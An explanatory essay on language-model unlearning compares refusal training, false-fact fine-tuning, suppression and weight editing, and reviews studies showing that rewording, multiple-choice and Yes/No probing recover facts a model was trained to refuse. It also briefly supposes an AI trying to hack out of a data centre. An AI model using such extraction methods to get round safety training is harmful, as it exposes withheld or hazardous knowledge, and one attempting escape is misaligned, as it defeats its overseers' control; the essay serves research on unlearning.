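# Can training a language model on false facts delete what it knows, or does it only change what the model says?

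## What counts as deleting a fact, and the ways of retraining a model against it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. People want this for several reasons. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a language model may have memorised details of their lives. Publishers object to models that can reproduce their books. Some of what a model learns from scientific papers and the open web might help someone make a weapon. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, a set of tests for unlearning, note that the obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted text, but that this costs too much for large models. Developers instead train the finished model a little further. They can teach it to decline the question or to give a false answer.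 With either method, the true answer may disappear from the replies but remain in the model.

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same whatever the model reads. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the text it is reading, so they change with the text. Training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning does it again on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

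The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. A model that has read much of the web will complete "The WHO was founded in" with that year, but its weights contain no database row that an engineer could delete. This harmless example comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which uses the question "1948 or 1949?" because general knowledge can rule out a date a million years ago but can't determine the exact year.

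Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the founding years of a few hundred international bodies, including the WHO's. Those facts are the forget set. The retain set is what the model must keep, such as the fact that the WHO has its headquarters in Geneva. A researcher might then examine the model's internals with a probe, a small classifier or decoder trained to read information from the activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed contains the right year. A probe can miss a fact stored in the weights if the fact doesn't show in the activations for the text being processed.

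### What would have to go

When the question is what a model has lost, a fact counts as deleted if the weights no longer carry information about the true answer. In Deeb and Roger's thought experiment, if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning the founding date should not be predictably different.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training documents, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without them. If developers remove a hundred documents that give the WHO's founding year and retrain from scratch, the new model will still answer 1948, because thousands of other documents contain it. This counts as unlearning by their definition, even though the model still contains the fact.

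*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) deals with facts that a model can no longer recall directly but can rebuild from related ones. For example, a model that had lost the WHO's founding year, 1948, could still work it out if it retained the fact that the WHO turned fifty in 1998. Whether this counts as a failure of deletion depends on whether deleting a fact includes deleting the related facts that imply it, and people who ask for a fact's removal seldom specify this.

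Many unlearning methods are not designed to delete knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to keep it out of the output. It presents the second kind as the pragmatic choice because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. "Unlearning" commonly refers to both, so a reader can learn little from a paper's title about what its method does to the weights.

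### The same fact in each kind of training

Here is an example of the text each method might train on for a fact about the WHO. The refusal comes from Jin and colleagues' training data, the sentence with 1949 comes from Deeb and Roger, and the news article is invented.

| Method | What the model reads | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | "When was the WHO founded?" | Raises the probability of "I don't have that information." |
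| Counterfactual tuning, question and answer | "When was the WHO founded?" | Raises the probability of "The WHO was founded in 1949." |
| Counterfactual tuning, documents | A news article: "Ministers met in Geneva in 2024 to mark 75 years since governments set up the WHO…" | Raises the probability of the whole article |
| Suppression | "The WHO was founded in 1948." | Lowers the probability of that sentence |
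| Knowledge editing | "The WHO was founded in" | Changes selected weights so that "1949" follows |

A refusal set needs variety, so it also pairs the same kind of question with "I'm not sure" or "That's something I need to look up." None of these replies contains a year, true or false.

The article in the third row assumes the false founding year and places a WHO anniversary in 2024 instead of 2023, without ever answering a question about the WHO. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies the developed form of this method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a language model writes many varied documents that all treat the false fact as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) lists news articles, textbook passages and scripts among the document types. A longer text also leaves room to settle awkward consequences of the false fact,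 such as what happened in 1948 if the WHO began in 1949.

Knowledge editing works on a smaller scale. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (World Health Organization, founded in, 1948), and try to replace the object. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The activations at the last token of the subject's name supply the key k. A short search then finds a value v that makes the model produce the new object, with a penalty for disturbing what the model otherwise associates with the subject. A single calculation changes W so that W·k = v, while altering its response to other keys as little as possible. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*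 (2026) gives the usual criteria for a good edit, none of which requires the old object to be gone: the model gives the new answer when asked (reliability), still gives it when the question is reworded (generality), and leaves unrelated answers unchanged (locality).

(Some writers, Yoon and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues among them, count counterfactual fine-tuning as editing too. The narrower sense, a targeted change to selected weights, is more useful for comparing methods.)

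### What the training asks for, in symbols

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For most of these methods the basic ingredient is the negative logarithm of a probability. If the model gives "1949" a probability of 0.01 after "The WHO was founded in", the loss on that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Once training has pushed the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Over a whole sentence the losses of the tokens add up. Writing p(a | b) for the probability of a given b, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, set out the objectives like this:

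- Refusal training minimises −log p(refusal | question).
- Counterfactual tuning minimises −log p(false answer | question), or −log p(false passage) when the training text is a document.
- Suppression minimises log p(true text), the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed.

The year 1948 appears in neither of the first two. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. If "1949" has a probability of 0.9 at that point in the sentence, "1948" can have at most 0.1. The loss does not constrain what the model predicts in other places where the fact might come up.

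Refusal training requires even less change to the stored fact. A refusal differs from the true answer from the first word, "I" instead of "The". Once the model is nearly certain of "I" and the stock phrase after it, the loss is close to zero, and the probability of "1948" after "The WHO was founded in" can be unchanged. A counterfactual answer shares its opening words with the true one, so most of the loss comes from the year, where the model would otherwise write 1948. This is some reason to expect counterfactual tuning to disturb the stored fact more than refusal training does, but it isn't proof, because a network can learn to output a different year without losing the original.

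Suppression does act on the true text, but its loss, log p, falls towards minus infinity as p, the probability of that text, approaches zero, so training has no natural stopping point. The objective also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) flattens the loss once the true text has become much less probable than it was at the start.

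All of these methods can damage knowledge that should be kept, so developers usually add a second term to the loss. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the general form as the loss on the forget set plus λ times the loss on the retain set, where λ sets how much weight the retained facts get.

Preference-based methods put a wanted and an unwanted answer into one loss. The standard one is direct preference optimization (DPO). With p₀ for the model before unlearning, its loss is, up to a constant factor,

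−log σ( β × [ log( p(wanted) / p₀(wanted) ) − log( p(unwanted) / p₀(unwanted) ) ] )

where both answers follow the same question, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls when the wanted answer gains on its starting point relative to the unwanted one. Jin and colleagues use an invented description of a person as the wanted text and an accurate description as the unwanted text. A refusal can take the wanted place as well.

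In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) have the original model write plausible alternatives to the true answer. Their method, AltPO, can pair the true answer with several of these, such as 1946, 1949 and 1951, so that the model does not become confident in any one falsehood. The true answer, 1948, does enter this loss, as the answer to make less likely. But the loss still depends on the probability of an answer to a question, and it can fall even if the weights still hold the fact.

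### Four places the fact can end up

After any of this training, the true year could be in one of four conditions. These are idealised, and different facts in a real model may be in different conditions.

Training may delete the fact, in which case nothing in the weights favours 1948 over nearby years. The weights may well hold 1949 instead, if the training supplied it.

The fact may be hidden behind a refusal. In that case, the model has learned to recognise a kind of question and decline it, but whatever used to produce the answer 1948 is still intact.

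A fact may be overridden by a correction behaviour, meaning that the model still holds the true fact but has learned to replace it with the false one. For example, if every false year in the training data were the true year plus one, a network could fit the data by recalling the true year and adding one, which would require it to retain the true year. Research on knowledge editing describes related ideas. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit "superficial" when the model seems to have learned the new fact but returns to the old one under carefully built prompts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes edits that block the retrieval of a fact that remains encoded.

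The fact may also remain in the model alongside a false one, with nothing to mark which is true. This falls between keeping the fact and deleting it. If the year could have been any of four, all equally likely, knowing it is worth two bits of information. A model that treats 1948 and 1949 as equally likely and rules out the other two years still has one bit, but it has none for the question "1948 or 1949?" With enough equally likely false answers, the result approaches deletion, even though nothing has been erased.

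Three simple checks would classify these conditions differently. For the check in the last column of the table, someone fine-tunes the model on the correct founding years of other organizations in the forget set, then asks it when the WHO was founded. The WHO's founding year can't be inferred from the others, so if the model answers 1948, the fact was still in its weights before the fine-tuning.

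| End state | Asked for the year | Shown 1947, 1948, 1949 and 1950 | Retrained on other removed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Guesses or declines; gives 1949 if the training supplied it | Picks 1948 about one time in four; picks 1949 if the training supplied it | No better on the WHO than before |
| Hidden behind a refusal | Declines | Declines, or picks 1948 if the refusal does not extend to lists | Answers 1948 |
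| Overridden by a correction | Answers 1949 | Picks 1949 where the correction applies, otherwise 1948 | Answers 1948 |
| Beside a false rival | Answers 1948 or 1949, perhaps varying with the wording | Divides its picks between 1948 and 1949 | Still divided between the two |

These entries follow from the definitions, and real models may not match them. The first column is the least informative, because after counterfactual tuning a model could answer "1949" in three of the four conditions, and a model that declines to answer may have lost the fact or only stopped stating it. The last column separates a correction from a rivalry. If retraining on other facts is enough to make the model settle on 1948, something in the model distinguished the true year from the false one.

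How firmly a model holds to 1949 is another separate question. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth and contrast it with mere parroting. A model might use the false year in all its reasoning and still have the true one in its weights.

### Who needs which

For privacy, whether it is enough to stop a model from disclosing a fact depends on what the person requesting deletion was promised. Yoon and colleagues grant that it is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see. Someone who invokes a right to erasure may expect more. If the model has only been trained to refuse to give a home address, the address is still stored, and an unusual prompt could reveal it. Counterfactual tuning adds another problem because it replaces a true statement about a real person with a false one. A conspicuous refusal or a nonsensical answer can also reveal that the training data once contained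 something about that person, a risk Mekala and colleagues raise for unlearning in general.

The worry with hazardous knowledge is that a determined user will extract it. Models are already trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat that training. Deeb and Roger find unlearning appealing because no prompt can extract knowledge that the weights do not contain. Teaching the model a false alternative might work nearly as well as deletion if the user cannot tell a working procedure from a broken one. It would work badly for facts that are easy to check, such as those about the WHO, which anyone can look up.

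The standard for deletion is strictest when a model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter replies and watch for suspicious questions, so the model's refusals aren't the only safeguard. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters off, read the activations and retrain the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning from suppressed output, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained without the data it was meant to forget. In the survey's ranking, only true forgetting holds against an attacker who has the weights.

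## Why a changed answer does not by itself show that a fact is gone

If a model used to answer 1948 and now answers 1949, its weights have changed, but the change could be to the stored fact or only to the last step before the reply. To tell which, we need an exact version of the test for deletion, which concerns the weights rather than the replies.

### Deletion as zero information

Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning process, so that U(θ) is the set of weights the developer ends up with. By Deeb and Roger's definition, U removes the fact if and only if

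I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information: how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A choice among n equally likely answers carries log₂(n) bits of uncertainty, so two answers carry 1 bit and 1,024 carry 10. Mutual information is the uncertainty about Y beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, or H(Y) − H(Y|X) in the notation of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Suppose someone begins with no idea whether the year is 1948 or 1949, studies the weights, and comes away 90% sure, with good reason. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights supplied 0.53 of the original 1 bit. If the mutual information is zero, no study of the weights, however thorough, gets anyone past fifty-fifty.

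Information is commonly defined for random variables and not for a single set of weights, as Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) acknowledge in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, an earlier paper on forgetting in image classifiers. The WHO has only one founding year and the developer has only one model, but we can extend the thought experiment about a WHO founded in 1949 to many training runs, half in that world and half in ours. Every model goes through the same unlearning. Someone then receives one finished model and has to say which world it came from. If they can do better than chance, the fact has not been deleted. The weights will also differ between runs for accidental reasons, which doesn't matter as long as those differences are unrelated to the year.

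One complication is that the two worlds would also differ in other ways, such as the date of the WHO's fiftieth anniversary. Golatkar and colleagues count only information beyond what the retained data already imply, so they would not count the fact that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes, which anyone could guess. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing facts that nobody could realistically work out from the rest of the training data.

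Golatkar and colleagues' definition is about training examples, whereas Deeb and Roger's is about an answer, whichever documents it came from. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for also removing the concept or behaviour those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues, however, want to reserve "unlearning" for roughly what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining.

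### Why low loss is not deletion

The training losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to certain texts, so overriding a fact can satisfy counterfactual tuning as well as deleting it. For example, a small circuit near the output might detect questions about the WHO's founding and change the answer from 1948 to 1949. Anyone who disabled that circuit, or read the activations just before it, would still get 1948. Adding a retain set doesn't help, because it only protects other facts, which the circuit doesn't affect.

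Yoon and colleagues write out these objectives and add another kind, which pushes the model's predictions on the forgotten topic towards a uniform spread over its vocabulary. This spread is a trained output like the others, and a model can produce it while still holding the original fact. It looks more like ignorance than the other outputs do, but a model that had never read about the WHO's founding would not give every word the same probability. It would probably name a plausible year in the twentieth century.

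A much more demanding objective is to train a model to match the outputs of one that never learned the material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that even models trained this way "retain latent capabilities" that an adversary can bring out. Distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first one's outputs, did remove these capabilities. This fits the definition, because if the second network starts from random weights, it can get information about the answer only from the outputs it imitates, whereas the first network started with the answer in its weights.

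To make a face classifier forget one person, Golatkar and colleagues deleted that person's row from its final layer. The classifier then got every picture of that person wrong, although all the earlier layers were unchanged. They also tried fine-tuning on random labels and training to increase the loss, which produced error rates of about 90% and 100%, respectively, on the forgotten person. Both networks relearned the person very quickly, which suggests that they had lost little.

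Successful forgetting does not always mean total failure. When Golatkar and colleagues tried to make a network forget only a hundred pictures of a person, a network retrained from scratch without those pictures still recognised about 85% of them, because it had seen others of the same face. A network that got all hundred wrong would have stood out. They call this the Streisand effect, where a poor attempt at forgetting can make the forgotten material more noticeable. Their own method adds noise to the weights and gives an upper bound on the information left. For the hundred faces, the better of two versions could guarantee only that no more than about 4,300 bits remained. The true amount may be far smaller, but a bound that high falls far short of showing that the information was deleted.

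It is easier to show that information remains than that it is gone. If any method of reading the model predicts Y better than chance, the mutual information must be above zero, while a failed attempt may only mean that the method was too weak. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) apply this logic to language models in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They found that a linear probe could still pick out the texts in the forget set after unlearning, even where measures based on the model's output suggested success. But their Y is whether a text belonged to the forget set, not the answer to a question. The unlearning itself might cause a model to process those texts in a recognisable way, so the result shows that a trace remains, but not that any particular answer does.

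### What a false answer gives away

Counterfactual tuning has a further problem under this definition, because the false answer can carry information about the true one. The figures below are a worked example, not a published result. The example uses a question with four equally likely answers, so learning the right one provides 2 bits of information. It assumes that someone can see which false answer the developer trained in and knows the rule for choosing it. The figures count only what the false answer reveals and ignore whatever is left of the original fact.

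| Rule for choosing the replacement | What the reader can conclude | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, at random | Three answers are still possible | 2 − log₂(3) = 0.415 bits |
| All three wrong answers, trained equally | The true answer is the one left out | 2 bits |
| One of the four at random, with no regard to which is true | Nothing | 0 bits |

In the first row, a reader who finds 1949 in the model knows that the answer is not 1949. That leaves three candidates and log₂(3) ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Adding more wrong answers reveals more, since two would reveal 1 bit and three would reveal the answer. This matters for Random Incorrect Answer, a method Deeb and Roger tested, which trains the model on one text for every incorrect option in a multiple-choice question.

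Only the blind draw reveals nothing, but the "false" answer it picks will be true for about a quarter of the facts. A developer who checks the list and removes those is back to the case in the first row. So counterfactual tuning that always avoids the truth can't quite meet the definition, even if it erases the original fact completely.

How much a wrong answer reveals about the true one depends on the number of plausible answers. With only two, any wrong answer reveals the truth. Roger (2024) makes this point in the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, about a hypothetical tool that replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover all the facts "by just swapping the answers". With 1,024 equally likely answers, one random wrong answer reveals only about 0.0014 bits, which is negligible.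 But the wrong answer must be chosen at random. If the false year is always the true year plus one, it reveals the true year however many years are possible. Plausible alternatives written by a language model could have a milder form of this problem if they tend to cluster around the true date.

A refusal reveals 0 bits by this count, because the reply is "I don't have that information" whatever the true year is. But the weights may still hold all 2 bits, so the table gives only a minimum for what a finished model contains. Suppressing the true answer may instead reveal it. If training has made 1948 abnormally improbable without changing the probabilities of 1947, 1949 and 1950, a reader who knows the method can infer that 1948 is the true year.

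The same arithmetic shows why a low score on the forget set is a poor measure of deletion. Suppose a model answers many four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. At 25% accuracy, its answers carry no information about the truth. At 40% they carry about 0.08 bits per question, and at 0% they carry 0.415 bits, because every answer rules one option out. A benchmark that rewards the lowest possible accuracy therefore favours a model that is always wrong over one that is right 40% of the time, even though the first model's answers reveal more. Yoon and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression of the output.

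### False facts that a model cannot tell from true ones

Zero mutual information is a very strict standard. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the worst possible attacker, one who knows the whole training procedure and could, for example, simulate every possible training run. Real attackers have less to work with. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but to someone who can't break the code they are nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

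I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V is the uncertainty left by the best method in V. If V includes every possible method, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, V-information can be close to zero even when mutual information is large, and computation such as decryption can increase it.

Roger argues that teaching a model false facts may make its knowledge useless without erasing it. The developer takes documents about a dangerous subject, writes false information into them, and fine-tunes the model on the result. If the developer does this well, the model ends up with true and false facts about the subject and can't tell which are which. Roger thinks this is "almost as bad as not knowing any fact about the topic". In one example, an AI system tries to hack its way out of a data centre, but 90% of the software vulnerabilities it knows about are fake, and trying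 a fake one would probably get it caught. It still knows some real vulnerabilities, but its first attempt has a 90% chance of failing, and a plan that needs three real ones has about a one in a thousand chance of working.

Measured in bits, a fact can be mostly intact even when the model can no longer pick out the true answer. Suppose a fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so that knowing it is worth 10 bits. Suppose also that training leaves the true answer in place but adds one false rival, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two. Only 1 bit is missing and the other 9 remain, which is far from deletion by Deeb and Roger's definition. Now suppose a task needs ten such facts, all correct. Guessing between two candidates each time gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 tries. The model has kept 90% of the information but is almost useless for the task, at least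 if a failed try has serious consequences.

A fact can therefore become unusable without being deleted. If the weights hold both the true fact and a false rival, and nothing in them distinguishes the two, the information about which is true has to come from outside the weights. The coded messages are different, because more computation would recover them completely. The rival may be distinguishable, however, if the false facts follow a rule. If each false year were the true year plus one, for example, the earlier year in each pair would be the true one. Subtler signs might also identify the true fact, but experiments would have to show whether implanted facts carry them.

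The number of attempts also depends on what the attacker can check. If the attacker can see only whether the whole task worked, finding the right combination can take up to 1,024 attempts. If the attacker can check each fact separately, ten checks are enough, because ruling out one of a fact's two candidates identifies the other as true. Someone with no information about the ten facts would face 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

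Deeb and Roger accept that removal is "a property stronger than strictly required", since making information hard to reach may be enough for safety. They still prefer to aim for removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to assess and researchers have tended to overestimate it. Falsehoods that seem indistinguishable from the truth raise the same problem, because they give no protection if a later attacker finds a way to tell the two apart.

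Roger also has reservations about the idea. The simplest version, Random Incorrect Answer, did not work. Judging by the table above, one possible reason is that this method trains on every option except the true one. But the original fact may just as well have survived the training. Ordinary users could also end up believing things the developer made up. Roger adds that a laboratory known to plant falsehoods might find it harder to make credible promises to its AI systems, such as promising to pay them.

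The remaining drawbacks involve outside information. Someone could publish a list of the planted falsehoods, which everyone else could then use to rule them out. Or people could ask the model the same question many times and filter the different answers against an external source.

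## Asking for the same fact in a different form

The easiest way to look for a surviving fact is to ask about it in another form. Suppose a model gives no answer when asked what year the WHO was founded. A tester can list four years and ask for the letter of the right one, ask "Was the WHO founded in 1948?", put the question in Spanish, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to several years.

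An open question requires the model to write the year, which is the output that the training targeted. A multiple-choice question supplies the year, so the model only has to recognise it and write "B". A model that has learned to start its reply with "I don't have that information" may never have been trained to refuse a request for a single letter. Testers can also rule out refusal by ignoring the written reply and checking which of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability.

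Guessing gets two-option questions right half the time and four-option questions a quarter of the time, provided the options are equally plausible. A score clearly above that means the model still has some of the original knowledge, while a score at chance means only that this form of the question didn't reveal any. How far above chance a score must be depends on the number of questions. On 120 four-option questions, guessing scores 25% give or take about 4 points, so 28% could easily be luck, but 40% would be strong evidence that some knowledge remains.

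After counterfactual tuning, a model may pick 1949 every time. The tester then has to take 1949 off the list and see whether the model prefers 1948 to the other years.

Multiple-choice questions can also mislead when testers use nothing else. If a model declined every open question but got every multiple-choice question right, its training would seem to have done nothing, judging by the multiple-choice results alone. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, argues for this reason that testers can't fully judge refusal-based methods with multiple choice and need open questions as well.

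### A model made to forget Harry Potter

In the best-known early case, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used a kind of counterfactual tuning to try to make Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest an ordinary replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the model on the text with these replacements and recorded which tokens it predicted next. Then they trained it to predict those same tokens when given the original text.

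A second ingredient dealt with cases where the translated text still led back to the books. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on Harry Potter, so that it brought up the books at every opportunity, and marked down any token that this copy favoured. If t is the score that the model gives a token after the translated text, and r is the copy's score after the original text, the target score was

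t − α × max(0, r − t)

with α set to 5. The final fine-tuning took about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, against 184,000 hours for the model's pretraining.

By Eldan and Russinovich's own measures, the training worked very well. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero. A "familiarity" score, based on how the model continued 300 passages about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It still leaked a few facts, such as including "Hogwarts" when asked for a list of fictional schools. They warned that their tests might be "blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", and they released the model so that others could try.

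Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed that the retrained model's familiarity was 77% lower than the original's. But when they wrote 1,239 trivia questions about the books, the retrained model did nearly as well as the original with two options to choose from, and slightly better on questions that called for a short written answer.

Lynch and colleagues suggest that the two-option result is partly due to vocabulary. The training had taught the model to avoid words from the books, but it can answer "A" or "B" without them. That can't be the whole explanation, because a short written answer usually does need a name. They also point out that answering questions is a different task from continuing a story. The training had mainly changed how the model continued stories, which is also what the familiarity score measured.

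The evidence from other languages is more mixed. Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian and found the retrained model still less familiar with the books than the original. This suggests that the unlearning carried over, but they gave the result little weight because Llama-2 was poor in both languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian brought out facts about Harry Potter very easily. When asked in Russian who he was, the model correctly replied that he was a character from J. K. Rowling's novels. These findings are compatible, because a single right answer that the model wouldn't give in English shows that some knowledge survived, even if the average over many prompts suggests that less of it is easy to reach.

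### Models trained to say "I don't know"

Asking in a different form should be especially likely to recover a fact after refusal training, since the training loss doesn't involve the true answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions about knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. For the refusal method, they had a language model write questions from biology texts, paired each question with a stock refusal, and fine-tuned on the pairs. They measured what share of about 1,200 open-ended questions each model refused to answer, and how often it picked the right answer from a list.

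One model with eight billion parameters (the paper calls it Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another) scored 71.09% on multiple-choice questions before refusal training and 70.70% after it. Four methods that suppress the true text lowered the same model's accuracy to between 26% and 28%, close to guessing, but they also badly damaged its general knowledge.

The 70.70% is weaker evidence than it looks, because refusal training had hardly taught this model to refuse. It declined only 15% of the open questions, up from 6% before training, so we would expect it to still be able to pick answers from a list. Another model, Zephyr-7B, provides stronger evidence, because its refusal-trained version declined relatively often and still kept a high multiple-choice accuracy. Gu and colleagues call this "masked knowledge".

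The researchers also tested whether refusals last by asking the model, after each one, whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The refusal-trained eight-billion-parameter model maintained its refusal 35% of the time. The original model refused only a few times, but maintained 94% of those refusals.

A model can stop refusing even when it has little knowledge to reveal. In another experiment from the same paper, a Zephyr model received refusal training after its multiple-choice accuracy had already fallen close to chance. It declined 63% of open questions, but only 26% when the follow-up question was included. A model in this position will presumably make something up, so the tester has to check whether its answer is right to show that knowledge survived.

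The paper's own method, ReVa, trains the model's activations on forgotten material towards the pattern they show when the model admits ignorance. After a separate unlearning step followed by ReVa, the model declined to answer 61% of open questions, or 45% after the follow-up, and scored about 31% on multiple choice. With ReVa alone, the model declined only 2.4% of open questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at the original model's 64.7%.

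Multiple-choice tests can also make a model appear to admit ignorance when it isn't doing so. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and a model trained with the suppression method NPO chose it 71% of the time. When they replaced the text of that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", the model still chose it 71% of the time, because it had learned to avoid the first four letters. In a separate run with the options shuffled, an NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

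### A refusal with a false answer behind it

A developer might combine the two kinds of training in the hope that anyone who disables the refusal gets a false answer. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, came closest to testing this. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to decline questions about geography and to name a plausible wrong place if someone disabled the refusal. Both copies declined all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

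Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose candidate answers, for example Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the retrained model about each candidate separately ("Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No") and scored the candidate c by

log p(Yes | question, c) − log p(No | question, c)

The candidate with the highest score counted as the model's answer. The model could not decline to answer, because the score uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, the retrained copies selected it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the intact Qwen3-8B. This method required no further training.

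The retrained copies had therefore kept most of their ability to tell the right place from the wrong ones. Nine times out of ten, no wrong place on the list ranked above the true one. But the small model wrote the lists, and they may not have included the false answer taught in training.

However, across all 159 facts, including those where the list lacked the true answer, the retrained copies were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most frequent answer was right 85.2% of the time. An attacker who already had the small model would have gained nothing by consulting the larger one. These are also easy facts, and Proud and Fram had looked at some of them while planning the experiment.

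How much this weakens the evidence that the knowledge survived depends more on how many different candidates each list held than on how often the small model was right. With three candidates, guessing would be right a third of the time, but a list with only one tests nothing. The two overall figures imply that the lists contained the true answer for about 92% of the facts. On those facts, the small model's favourite would also have been right about 92% of the time, slightly more than the retrained copies' 90.8%. But the retrained copies judged each candidate without seeing which one the small model favoured, so their preference for the true answer came from their own weights. The experiment would have been cleaner with facts the small model didn't know.

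Proud and Fram found a similar gap between producing and recognising an answer using another approach. They trained Qwen3-8B to decline questions about invented films and their directors, added a defence meant to mislead anyone trying to remove the refusal, and then removed the refusal. The resulting models wrote the correct director for between 0% and 46% of the test questions, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. Yet the defended models ranked the true director first among four options for 94% to 99% of the facts. The comparison is loose because the two measurements used different facts. Proud and Fram also considered only attacks that left ranking accuracy at 90% or more, so this selection accounts for some of the high ranking score.

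### When rewording brings nothing back

Other methods have stood up to rewording much better. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland reported that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy after unlearning by up to 1,750%, and suggested that the model had kept the information all along. A 1,750% rise multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting score can't have been above about 5%. If the questions had four options, that is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Part of the apparent recovery could then come from the model answering in the right format.

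Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using eight unlearning methods and models from three families, again on the biology questions from WMDP. They reworded each question in several ways, such as turning it into a conversation or a poem, translating it, or removing its technical terms. They also tried putting irrelevant text before it. They scored both the letter the model wrote and the letter to which it assigned the highest probability.

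Two of the methods show why the format matters. RMU trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text move towards a random direction. ELM ("Erasure of Language Memory") also aims to erase the knowledge while preserving general ability. Both lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%. But only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. The ELM model gave one of these letters 90% of the time but chose the wrong one more often.

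The RMU model's garbled replies mostly did not hide right answers, although the 40% looks like evidence that they did. When Jang and colleagues read the probabilities of the four letters directly, accuracy was close to that of the written replies. The model may just have lost less knowledge on the questions it answered properly.

ELM failed one of the tests badly. Putting one kind of irrelevant text before the question raised the model's accuracy to 57.3%, which is 78% of the original model's performance if 25% counts as zero. Neither that text nor any of the rewordings made a comparable difference to the other seven methods. Three of those seven, including RMU, also kept the models' general abilities close to the original. The other four damaged general ability, so they may have resisted the tests partly because the models had become worse at everything.

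Most of these methods disturb the activations or suppress the text, and few resemble refusal training or counterfactual tuning. Their good results therefore don't apply to a model that has learned to decline or to give a false year.

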